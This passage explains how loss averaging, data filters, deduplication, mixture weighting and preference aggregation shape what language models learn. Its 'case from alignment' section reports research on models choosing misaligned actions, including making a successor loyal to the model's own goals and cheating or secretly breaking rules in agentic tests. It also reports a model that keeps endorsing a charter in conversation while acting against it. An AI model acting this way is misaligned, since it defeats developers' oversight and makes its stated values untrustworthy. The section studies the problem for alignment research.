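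the sum over answers of [advantage × (sum of *r* over the answer's tokens)] ÷ (total length of the G answers)

Every token in answers to the same problem then has equal weight. The researchers had noticed gibberish and repetition in many very long answers, which GRPO penalized too weakly. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model, the new rule raised its accuracy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 41% to 42%. They had already made three other changes, so the rule might have added more or less on its own. The researchers say its main benefits were more stable training and healthier growth in answer length.

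The rules also differ in how they treat problems with long answers. Consider a batch with two problems and two answers to each. These are the shares of the total weight, before the advantages come in:

| Answer | Tokens | Equal weight for each answer (GRPO) | Token average within each problem (DAPO's formula) | Equal weight for every token (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, first answer | 100 | 25% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
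| Problem 1, second answer | 300 | 25% | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| Problem 2, first answer | 1,600 | 25% | 22.2% | 40% |
| Problem 2, second answer | 2,000 | 25% | 27.8% | 50% |

Each problem gets half of the weight under the first two rules, but problem 2 gets 90% under the third. Software that averages over all tokens in the batch, instead of separately for each problem, produces the same shares as the third rule.

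*DCPO* (2025) objects that token averaging can let length outweigh the advantage. In its example, answer A has 500 tokens and an advantage of 1, while answer B has 1,500 tokens and an advantage of 0.5. Token averaging weights each answer by its share of the tokens, so A contributes 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and B contributes 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The answer with the smaller advantage therefore has more influence. With equal weights, the contributions would be 0.5 and 0.25. This describes token averaging fairly, but by Liu and colleagues' argument, a longer answer should contribute more terms because generating it involved more choices.

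Experiments haven't settled which rule is best. *Part I* (2025), the first part of a study of reinforcement-learning techniques, compared the two kinds of averaging on two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Token averaging worked better on the base version, which had only been pretrained. Giving each answer equal weight worked better on most datasets for the version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers suggest that this second version already reasoned reliably, so weighting tokens equally was unnecessary or even harmful.

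Researchers also disagree about how much the length bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that its effect is small in GRPO, because the contributions of good and bad answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a related method. But in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO's averaging tended to give wrong answers that were much longer than its right ones. Liu and colleagues would predict this, although hard problems could also produce long wrong answers under any rule.

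Dividing by length can also help. In preference optimization, the standard method, DPO, compares the total log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer. The Tülu 3 team found that dividing each total by the answer's length worked best of the methods it tried. One reason to expect this is that people and models that judge answers often prefer longer ones, and the division should make training less likely to exaggerate that preference.

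### How rewards weight the problems

GRPO contains another hidden weight, because it divides each problem's advantages by the standard deviation of that problem's rewards. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If a model gets five out of ten attempts right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. If it gets one or nine out of ten right, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the division multiplies them by about 3.3.

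Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because it gives extra weight to problems that are almost always or almost never solved. The half-solved problem still has the larger average absolute advantage, at 1.0 compared with 0.6. Without the division, the figures would be 0.5 and 0.18, so the division narrows the relative gap. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

*Part I* reports that removing a similar division made training more stable on easy problems, where almost all rewards were the same, and made little difference on hard ones. However, that test used the standard deviation of the whole batch. Dividing by it scales every problem's advantages by the same factor, so the test measured the effect of changing the size of the training steps, not the balance between problems.

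None of these rules changes how many problems of each kind the dataset contains. Panaganti and colleagues argue that the most common kinds are often easier.

### What a filter does to a group's share

Discarding an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) makes the connection in the other direction, and interprets weights on tokens as a form of data curation. If a filter keeps a different fraction of each group, it changes the groups' shares:

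new share = (old share × group's retention rate) ÷ overall retention rate

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a dataset, and a filter keeps 30% of the group and 60% of everything else. The filter keeps 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 57% of the dataset overall, so the group's new share is 0.03 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.3%. The filter's effect on the group's share depends only on the ratio between the two retention rates, so keeping half of the group and all of the other data would have the same effect. Multiplying the group's losses by 0.5 would also reduce its share of the total weight to 5.3%, but it would keep all of the group's examples, while the filter leaves fewer to learn from.

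Several mild filters can together sharply reduce a group's share of the data. If each of five filters keeps 80% of the group and 95% of everything else, together they keep about 33% of the group and 77% of the rest. A group that made up 10% of the data before filtering would make up about 4.5% afterward.

### The C4 blocklist

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines the filters behind C4, a collection of English web pages that Google researchers used to train the T5 language model. C4 started as one month's snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. To keep only natural English, C4's creators removed lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be in English. They also removed every page that contained a word on a list of "dirty, naughty,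 obscene, or otherwise bad words".

Under the last rule, a single listed word is enough to exclude a page, whatever the page is about. Dodge and colleagues found that the rule disproportionately removed text in dialects associated with minorities, such as African American English, and text discussing LGBTQ+ identities. Because these kinds of text were retained at below-average rates, their shares of C4 fell.

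To make such comparisons possible, they recreated the dataset with different filters:

| Version | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages before the other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 1,270 |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |

The blocklist removed only about 8% of the remaining documents, but these contained about 21% of the tokens, so they were on average more than three times as long as the documents it kept. A rule that rejects a page for a single word would be expected to remove longer pages more often. If one word in 10,000 were on the list and listed words occurred at random, 99% of 100-word pages would pass, compared with 37% of 10,000-word pages. The filter therefore lowers the share of any group that tends to write long texts, even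 if its members use listed words no more often than anyone else. When training averages over tokens, the relevant retention rate is the fraction of tokens kept, which can be much lower than the fraction of documents kept.

Formal, polite text in full sentences passes filters like these easily. Google's patent search contributed more tokens to C4 than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents there came from offices that require a language other than English, so their English text may be machine-translated, even though the filters it passed were meant to select natural English.

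Measuring how filters affected a group requires examining the text they removed, or at least counting it, because the group's share of the finished dataset also depends on other factors. About 51% of C4's pages were hosted in the United States. India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria only 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Filters may have contributed to these differences, but so may the archive's coverage of the web and many foreign websites' use of American data centres.

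Filters can also change what the remaining text conveys about a group. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". The positive share was 73.2% for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. A filter that kept more of one source than the other would change the gap, even if both words remained equally common. A question-answering model showed a bias in the same direction, although this doesn't prove that C4 caused it.

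The audit compares datasets, so it can't show how much worse a model became at handling the removed dialects. Because the blocklist removed whole pages, it also removed a lot of text unrelated to the listed words.

### Quality scores and strict cutoffs

Instead of using fixed rules, developers can train a classifier to score each page's quality and keep the pages that score above a cutoff. The classifier learns what counts as quality from examples someone has chosen. If a group's writing resembles those examples less, it gets lower scores and developers keep a smaller share of it.

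A strict cutoff makes this effect stronger. Suppose quality scores follow a bell curve in every group, but one group's average is half a standard deviation lower than everyone else's. The group starts with a 10% share:

| Fraction kept from everyone else | Fraction kept from the group | Group's new share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 0.24% | 2.6% |

The classifier and the difference in average scores are the same in each row. Developers who raise the cutoff to get better text therefore also reduce the group's share. If the scores measured usefulness accurately, the group's text would be less useful on average, and its smaller share might be justified. If the classifier were partly measuring dialect or subject, the same cutoff would discard useful text. Developers can't tell from the scores alone which is the case.

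### Why developers filter

The case for filtering begins with the weights that an unfiltered dataset already has. On the raw web, each kind of text counts in proportion to how much of it people and machines publish, so spam and automatically generated pages get a large share. In C4, the filters other than the blocklist removed about 86% of the tokens, so each remaining token had about seven times its original share of the average.

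Removing pages of no value can determine what a model with limited capacity learns. It could bring useful facts above the threshold at which the model learns them, as with Gu and colleagues' invented biographies. It also saves computation on text that developers don't want a model to imitate.

The DAPO experiments provide evidence that filters can help in reinforcement learning. Ignoring answers that had been cut off at the length limit raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 36%. The last change in the series was to discard every problem that the model had answered correctly every time or never, and to draw new ones until the batch was full. This raised accuracy from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the changes. The discarded problems would have had no influence anyway, because their advantages would have been zero. The filter gave their places to problems that the model could learn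 from.

These results concern filters that remove examples with little or no useful signal, so they don't justify a filter whose errors fall mainly on one group. Developers can get the benefits of filtering and limit the harm by measuring the retention rate for each group they care about, then changing the cutoff or the weights where the rate is unreasonably low. They can also directly set each language's or subject's share of the training data when designing the mixture.

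### Copies as votes

Web collections contain many copies of the same text, and each copy adds to that text's weight. Deduplication removes the extra copies, and its effect on the weights follows the same retention formula. If a group with a 5% share has no duplicates, while everything else appears four times on average, deduplication keeps all of the group and a quarter of the rest, so the group's share rises to about 17%.

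Whether deduplication improves the weights depends on why the copies exist. Spam, advertisements and website menus appear many times because publishing them costs almost nothing. But people also copy laws, scripture, famous speeches and important news because they consider them worth repeating. In those cases the number of copies roughly measures importance, and deduplication discards that information.

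Copies also affect the probability a model assigns to a claim. In the earlier example, 70% of the texts with a given beginning continue with the claim X. If there are ten such texts, and five of the seven that continue with X are copies of one article, deduplication leaves three texts that continue with X and three that don't, so an ideal model's prediction falls from 70% to 50%. The lower figure is better if the copies all repeat one unchecked source, but worse if each publisher verified the article before reprinting it or if the aim is to predict what a reader will come across online.

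The scope of deduplication also affects the weights. Common Crawl takes a new snapshot of the web roughly every month, so a page that stays online for four years can appear in 48 snapshots. Deduplicating within each snapshot removes copies on other websites but leaves up to 48 copies of the page, so text that stays online longer gets more weight. Deduplicating across all snapshots leaves one copy, so the page counts no more than one that disappeared after a month.

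Deduplicating across snapshots can also change what kind of pages each one contains. If developers keep only the newest copy of every page, an old snapshot retains just the pages that later vanished or changed. Those may be worse than the pages removed from it, since owners tend to keep valuable pages online. Developers could instead keep some information about repetition, for example by weighting each text by the square root of its number of copies. A text with 100 copies would then count 10 times as much as a text with one.

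Repeating training data is a poor substitute for adding new data. The Tülu 3 team expanded a preference dataset with 64,000 prompts to 383,000 examples by pairing up more of the existing answers to each prompt. On average, the resulting model did about as well as one trained on the original 64,000 examples, and it did slightly worse on three benchmarks. Adding new prompts improved the results. Most of the extra examples weren't exact copies, so removing exact copies might harm results even less.

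The effects of counting, filtering and deduplication multiply. The earlier collection has 900 posts of 100 tokens each and 100 reports of 10,000 tokens each. A filter that keeps 30% of the posts and 60% of the reports lowers the posts' share of the tokens from about 8% to about 4%. If each distinct report that remains appears four times on average and each post appears once, deduplication raises the posts' share to about 15%. This leaves 270 posts and 15 reports, so if developers average over documents instead of tokens, the posts' share is about 95%.

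## How are the shares in a language model's training mixture chosen?

Developers build a language model's training data from several sources, such as web pages, code, scientific papers and encyclopedias. Researchers call these sources domains, and the training mixture is the list of domains and each one's share of the tokens. Filters and deduplication change the shares as a side effect, but developers can also set the shares directly by choosing how often to sample each domain during training.

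### Natural proportions and hand-set mixtures

If developers train on all their text exactly once, each domain's share is its number of tokens divided by the total. These natural proportions depend on what people have published, what a web crawler found and what the filters kept. Developers often depart from them because they think some domains are more useful per token than others.

*Dolma* (2024), which documents an open collection of three trillion tokens of English text and code, compares natural proportions with mixtures that its creators set by hand:

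| Mixture | Web | Code | Reference material | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything once | 83.5% | 13.8% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Reference material and books twice | 81.2% | 13.5% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Reference material and books twice, with 17% of the web pages and 8% of the code | 68.4% | 5.4% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

In the last row, reference material has almost ten times its natural share. Using it twice only doubles the share, and the rest of the increase comes from leaving out most of the web pages and code. In trials with one-billion-parameter models, all the mixtures, including one of only web pages, gave similar results on web text. Leaving out code made the models worse at predicting code.

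Early developers chose these shares mostly by judgement. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, describe the mixtures of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 2 as products of human intuition.

Many developers now use different mixtures at different stages of training. Midtraining, a shorter stage with more carefully selected data, follows the main pretraining run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the open OLMo 2 models, reports that it helped to keep each source's share roughly constant when midtraining grew longer. Filtered web pages made up about half of every version of the midtraining mixture. The mathematics data appeared once in the smallest version, twice in the next and four times in the largest. Even with this repetition, its share fell from 20.8% to 10.8% because the supply ran short.

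For the successor models, the team made a pretraining mixture of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods for this step. One sets the shares within the limits of what each source can supply, and the other repeats higher-quality text more often. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve coding, mathematics and answers to general-knowledge questions. A source that makes up 10% of that stage is less than 0.2% of all the training data, so its overall share would greatly understate its role.

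In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report training Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. They say they chose this breadth because most models serve only one language or a few widely used ones, and so neglect many potential users. They also removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from copies of the web collected earlier. Those pages therefore have zero weight in the mixture for reasons unrelated to their usefulness.

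If the 40% share for all the other languages were split equally, each would get only about 0.02%. Developers of multilingual models therefore also need a rule for dividing the data between languages.

### Sampling languages

The usual rule is to sample each language in proportion to its natural share raised to a power α:

new share = (natural share)^α ÷ (sum of the same quantity over all languages)

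Suppose one language has 99% of the text and another has 1%. With α = 0.3, the two quantities are in a ratio of about 4 to 1, which gives the smaller language about 20%. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, list the values that several multilingual models used, stated as a "temperature" equal to 1/α. Applied to the same two languages, they give these shares:

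| α | Smaller language's share | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | (natural proportions) |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | mBERT, mBART |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | VECO |
| 0.3 | 20.1% | XLM-R, mT5 |
| 0 | 50% | (equal shares) |

Another model, mmBERT, moved from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 as training went on.

Setting α = 1 treats every collected token as equally important, so a language matters in proportion to how much text the developers have in it, while α = 0 treats every language as equally important. Neither setting takes the number of speakers into account. A language with many speakers who write little online gets a small share at α = 1, and at α = 0 each of its speakers counts for far less than each speaker of a language with few speakers.

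For any α below 1, the shares also depend on what counts as a separate language. If developers list the smaller language as two dialects of equal size, α = 0.3 gives the dialects a combined 29% share, compared with 20% when the language is listed as one. At α = 1, splitting the language doesn't change its total share.

A value of α between 0 and 1 may be a compromise between these two views, but a developer can also arrive at one without favouring small languages. In the earlier calculation based on the formula of Rolf and colleagues, the best collection for a population split 95 to 5 took about 19% of its examples from the smaller group, because each additional example from a group helps less than the one before. Setting α = 0.5 gives the same share. However, the calculation assumes that the additional examples are new, and for a small language such examples may not exist.

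Suppose the collection has a trillion tokens, 10 billion of them in the smaller language, and training also uses a trillion tokens. A 20% share then requires 200 billion tokens in that language, so training would use each text about 20 times. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which up to about four passes through a dataset worked as well as new data, with diminishing returns after that. Stopping at four passes would limit the language to 40 billion tokens, or 4% of the training mixture.

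UniMax, a method with such a limit, gives every language an equal share unless that would repeat a language's text more than N times. Suppose three languages have 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens, training uses 300 billion, and N is 4. Equal shares would be 100 billion each, but the smallest language can supply only 40 billion. The other two split the remaining 260 billion, so the shares are about 43%, 43% and 13%. Chen, Miao and colleagues caution that N needs careful tuning, because a poor choice can harm the languages with plenty of text.

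How much those languages lose is hard to establish from finished models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus does best among fully open models on multilingual tests. On mostly English tests reported by Ettinger and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 70.2 on MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, and 36.2 on MATH, a mathematics test. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, trained mainly on English, scored 77.1 and 49.2. Apertus's smaller share of English may have contributed to this gap, but the two projects also used different filters, training methods and fine-tuning data. Measuring how much English loses would require models that differ only in their language shares.

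### DoReMi

Trying out mixtures on full-sized models is too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to learn good shares from small ones. DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses group DRO on excess loss, meaning that it gives more weight to domains where a model does worse than a reference model. It has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a fixed mixture, such as equal shares of every domain.
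2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO, which keeps updating the domains' weights according to the proxy's excess losses.
3. Average each domain's weight over the whole proxy run.
4. Train the large model in the ordinary way, with the averaged weights as the domains' shares.

Group DRO affects the large model only through the shares. The large model minimizes its average loss on the new mixture, and nothing in its training protects the domain where it does worst. The averaged weights can also be unreliable. Yuan and colleagues found that DoReMi's weights fluctuated sharply during training. They attribute this to noisy measurements of the loss on each domain, which arise because language models usually see each text only once, and say the weights may not stabilize until the model has gone through most of the data.

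DoReMi also treats each domain separately, although training on one domain often helps with another. Skill-It and DoGE take this into account. Skill-It trains a model on each domain alone and measures how much the model's loss falls on each of the others. DoGE raises a domain's weight when a training step on that domain would reduce the domains' combined validation loss.

### Predicting the best mixture from small runs

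Another approach, RegMix, predicts how well a model will do from the shares in its training mixture. Researchers train many small models on random mixtures, record how well each one does, and fit a formula or statistical model to the results. They then use it to search for the mixture with the best predicted result. RegMix's main experiment used 17 domains and 512 models with one million parameters each, and trained each model on a billion tokens (described in Mao and Du, 2026, *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*). The method assumes that mixtures keep their ranking when the models and datasets grow.

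"Mixing laws" use a specific formula. For each domain *i*, the predicted loss is

*c*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ × *e*^(−(*A*ᵢ₁ × share₁ + *A*ᵢ₂ × share₂ + …))

Here *c*ᵢ is the loss that no change in the mixture can remove, *b*ᵢ sets the size of the rest, and *A*ᵢⱼ measures how much training on domain *j* helps with domain *i*. If only a domain's own data lowers its loss, with *c* = 2, *b* = 1 and *A* = 3, raising its share from 10% to 20% lowers the loss by 0.19, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers it by only 0.02.

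The value of a domain can also depend on the other domains in the mixture. Mao and Du reanalysed the RegMix runs using a model with 153 terms, one for each domain and one for each pair of domains. Several domains that looked unhelpful by themselves became useful in combination with others, especially web text. Ranking domains individually and increasing the shares of the best ones could therefore produce a poor mixture.

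Random mixtures are less informative when there are many domains. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) divided web pages into 288 domains by topic and format. Mixtures drawn with the usual method had to stay close to the natural proportions to avoid exceeding limits on repetition, so the small models trained on them differed too little to show which domains helped. *LinMix* instead sets each domain's share to either zero or its permitted maximum, except for at most one domain that takes the remainder. A one-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture chosen this way for science questions answered 51.1% correctly, compared with 44.9% for RegMix, 43.5% for *Olmix* (2026), which fits a mixing law, and 43.6% for natural proportions. Each result comes from only one trained model.

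### Do the automatic methods beat equal shares?

*AIOLI* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested DoReMi, DoGE, Skill-It and a mixing law against stratified sampling, which gives every domain an equal share and needs no trial runs. The models had 160 million parameters and were trained on six combinations of domains, including web text, books, code and scientific papers. None of the four methods beat equal shares on all six combinations. In the worst case, a method's perplexity was 6.9 points higher than that of equal shares. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the average loss per token, so higher is worse.

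The researchers suggest that all four methods use a reasonable formula but put inaccurate numbers into it. When they fitted the formulas directly to the results of many training runs, the formulas accounted for about 97% of the variation in loss. But the methods' own estimates of how much each domain affects the others were often far from the fitted values. DoReMi, for example, in effect sets all of these estimates to zero. The researchers' own method, AIOLI, estimates these effects during training and adjusts the shares as it goes. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, by an average of 0.27 points.

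Equal shares had an advantage in this comparison because the score was an unweighted average over domains. If users wrote code nine tenths of the time, a score weighted to match might favour a very different mixture. The runs were also short, at about 80 million tokens for the combinations of two or three domains and 650 million for the combination of seven.

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, report better results for DoReMi. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6 billion and 30 billion tokens, DoReMi improved both perplexity and MMLU accuracy over the dataset's default proportions. The two findings are compatible, because DoReMi could improve on the default proportions and still be no better than giving each domain the same share.

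### Small experiments repeat scarce data less

Even an accurate small experiment can recommend the wrong mixture, because a small, valuable dataset repeats less often in a short run than in a long one. The number of passes through a dataset is

training tokens × dataset's share ÷ dataset's size

Suppose a dataset has 100 million tokens and a 20% share of the training mixture. The model goes through it 16 times in a run of 8 billion tokens, but only once in a trial one sixteenth as long. The trial makes a large share look better than it is, because every text in the dataset is still new to the model.

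Zhou and colleagues call this repetition mismatch. Their remedy is to shrink the dataset along with the run. With one sixteenth of the dataset, about 6 million tokens, the trial also makes 16 passes. They tested this by mixing WikiText, a set of about 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles, with ordinary web pages, and looking for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on new WikiText articles. The table shows how far the best mixture in a trial one sixteenth as long was from the best mixture in the full run:

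| Parameters | Error with the whole dataset | Error with the dataset reduced to match |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 points | 55 points |
| 124 million | 65 points | 20 points |
| 345 million | 75 points | 10 points |
| 757 million | 75 points | 5 points |
| 1.17 billion | 85 points | 10 points |

The errors are in percentage points of the mixture, so an error of 85 points means the recommended mixture is nearly the opposite of the right one. Matching the repetition helped every model except the smallest, and results for biomedical abstracts were similar.

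Developers can also correct for the mismatch by running trials of several lengths and extending the trend. For the largest model, two ordinary trials brought the error down to 9 points, but they used 19% as many tokens as the full run, while the single matched trial used about 6%. Small experiments can therefore still be useful if developers account for repetition, but many existing methods only limit it. Baniecki and colleagues report that RegMix caps a domain at 15 times its natural share, while *Olmix* allows at most four passes through any domain in the final run.

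Rankings also change with scale for reasons other than repetition. Yuan and colleagues show domains swapping ranks when the amount of data grows tenfold. Gu and colleagues found thresholds below which a small model may learn nothing from a source that would benefit a larger one.

### Benchmarks as the source of weights

Every automatic method needs a score to improve, and the shares it finds depend on that score. Baniecki and colleagues show this by running the same procedure with different benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities. They chose mixtures of 40 domains for each of three benchmarks and trained models with 4 billion parameters:

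| Benchmark | Effect on the mixture | Score, natural proportions | Score, chosen mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Less mathematics and code | 63.2% | 69.6% |
| MBPP (short programs) | More programming languages and software pages | 30.4% | 44.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | More mathematics and science | 21.4% | 33.7% |

The available text was the same each time, but a mathematics page was worth more than average when the developers measured performance in school mathematics and less than average when they measured common sense.

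Few people would choose some of the resulting weights by hand. In a version with 24 web topics, the HellaSwag mixture gave the largest permitted shares to health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. In HellaSwag, a model picks the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday scene, and pages on these topics presumably contain many descriptions of people doing things. The result is informative about HellaSwag, but it isn't a reason to give adult pages a larger share than science in a general-purpose model's training mixture.

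Developers of general-purpose models usually average the scores from many benchmarks, so a subject's weight in choosing the mixture depends on its share of the tests. If four of ten equally weighted tests are about mathematics, mathematics has 40% of the weight. A change that raises each mathematics score by 2 points and lowers each of the other six scores by 1 point improves the average by 0.2 points, so the method will select it.

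Ettinger and colleagues built a set of benchmarks to guide their data decisions for Olmo 3. They combined the scores of tests that measure similar abilities, which stops an ability from gaining weight just because many tests of it exist. They also removed some tests because small models' results on them were too noisy. This avoids arbitrary choices based on noise, but it also means that an ability has no influence on the mixture if small models can't show it reliably.

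The people who choose the benchmarks also set the priorities of a mixture tuned in this way. If none of the tests is in Icelandic, Icelandic text can get a share only by improving scores in other languages. The developers may not intend this, and the method doesn't warn them of it, because it outputs only a list of shares with a better predicted score. People who choose a mixture by hand at least have to decide how much Icelandic to include.

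### A case from alignment

Most mixture research aims at capabilities such as coding, but developers can also choose a mixture to influence how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether a language model behaves worse if its training data contain many descriptions of AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For one version, they filtered out most of this text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, describing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the good action in one version's documents and the bad action in the other's.

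The test was a set of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the rest. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning:

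| Training data | Questions with related documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, but removing this text had a smaller effect than adding 1% of documents about aligned AI, whose content matched the test much more closely. The effect of the added documents persisted after fine-tuning that included general safety examples. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% with the aligned documents and 34% without them. Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because other researchers had already tuned the main dataset on several of those benchmarks, so almost any addition would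 lower the scores.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained models similar in size to o4-mini on documents from the same collection. On the same questions, the model trained on aligned documents again did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, but the differences were smaller. In most of the chat tests, these two models did about equally well, and both did at least as well as a model given no extra documents. In agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks and may be able to cheat or secretly break rules, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

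The designs differ in several ways:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the documents | About 1% of the data throughout pretraining and midtraining | The only data in a separate stage after pretraining |
| Amount | About 5.5 billion tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Fine-tuning on example answers and preferences, including safety examples | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training |
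| Tests | Questions with two options | The same questions, chat tests and agentic tests |

The studies agree about the direction of the effect on the one test they share. They disagree mainly about how far it extends, and Tice and colleagues could not have tested that on agentic tasks because their small models could not do them. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. But Tice and colleagues added only 500 million tokens of aligned documents in one experiment, as half of a final stage of 1 billion tokens. The misalignment rate after fine-tuning was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% they got by adding the documents throughout. The number of tokens alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the difference, though OpenAI's model was much more capable and its later training was different.

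In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of later training. They invented a task in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and midtrained a large model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the most profitable choice always agreed. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

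Averaging helps explain why 2% of the examples can have such a large effect. A model that always follows the charter and one that always maximizes profit have the same loss on the other 98%, because both give the right answer. Their losses differ only on the 2%, so the profit rule has the lower average loss however small that share is. The midtraining documents can influence which rule the model learns when the fine-tuning data fit both equally well, but with the 2% included, the data favored the profit rule. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

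The type of later training also mattered. With another model and examples in which the charter and profit always agreed, midtraining on the charter raised the rate of charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. This fits OpenAI's finding that the effect of the documents faded after reinforcement learning. But the comparison is loose, because Baines and colleagues trained the model on the same kind of decision they tested, while OpenAI's reinforcement learning covered mathematics, coding and reasoning.

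## Whose judgements count most when preference data are averaged?

The last stage of training a language model often uses people's judgements of its answers. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices by minimizing the average loss over all comparisons. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each comparison has equal weight in the average, so each annotator's weight is proportional to the number of comparisons they make.

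### From choices to scores

The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The loss on each comparison is the log loss, which treats the annotator's choice as the right answer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) write the objective as the average of this loss over the dataset, and note that usually only one person judges each pair. If a fraction *p* of the comparisons between A and B favour A, the average is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

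Suppose ten annotators compare brief answers (A) with detailed ones (B):

| | Annotators | Pairs labeled by each | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Prefer B | 6 | 20 | 120 |

A wins 77% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.2 points above B, although six of the ten annotators prefer B. If developers divide each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its annotator made, A's share falls to 40% and B scores 0.4 points above A.

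A larger reward model would not change this, because the input does not show who made each judgement, so the model has to use one score for everybody. Prompts that annotators label more often also get more weight, but a capable model can tell prompts apart and fit them all.

Prolific annotators skew the result only if they judge differently from the rest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averages one measure of annotators' responses twice, first counting every pair equally and then every annotator equally. The two averages differed by less than one point in every category. The comparison didn't involve training a model on each weighting, but it suggests that the ten-person example is more extreme than some real datasets.

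*Whose Preferences?*, a set of Stanford course slides from Machine Learning from Human Preferences, describes a tradeoff in which weighting by volume gives low variance but high bias, and weighting people equally does the opposite. This tradeoff holds if most of the noise is in individual labels. By the earlier formula, equal weights reduce the effective sample size in the example from 520 comparisons to about 294. But if most of the variation is between people, the formula should count people instead of comparisons, and weighting by volume reduces the effective number of annotators from ten to about 6.4. Equal weights would then reduce both bias and variance.

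### When the majority takes everything

Now suppose everyone labels the same number of pairs, and 90% of people prefer A. The reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. A language model trained only to maximize the reward will always give answer A, so one person in ten never gets the answer they prefer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a majority of just over half has the same effect, so the best policy switches from always B to always A when support for A rises past 50%.

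In practice, developers usually subtract a KL penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original model. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times *e*^(score ÷ λ). If A and B start out equally likely, A's probability is 90% at λ = 1, about 99% at λ = 0.5 and almost exactly 100% at λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore preserves the split in people's preferences at only one value of λ, but developers choose λ to limit how far the model moves.

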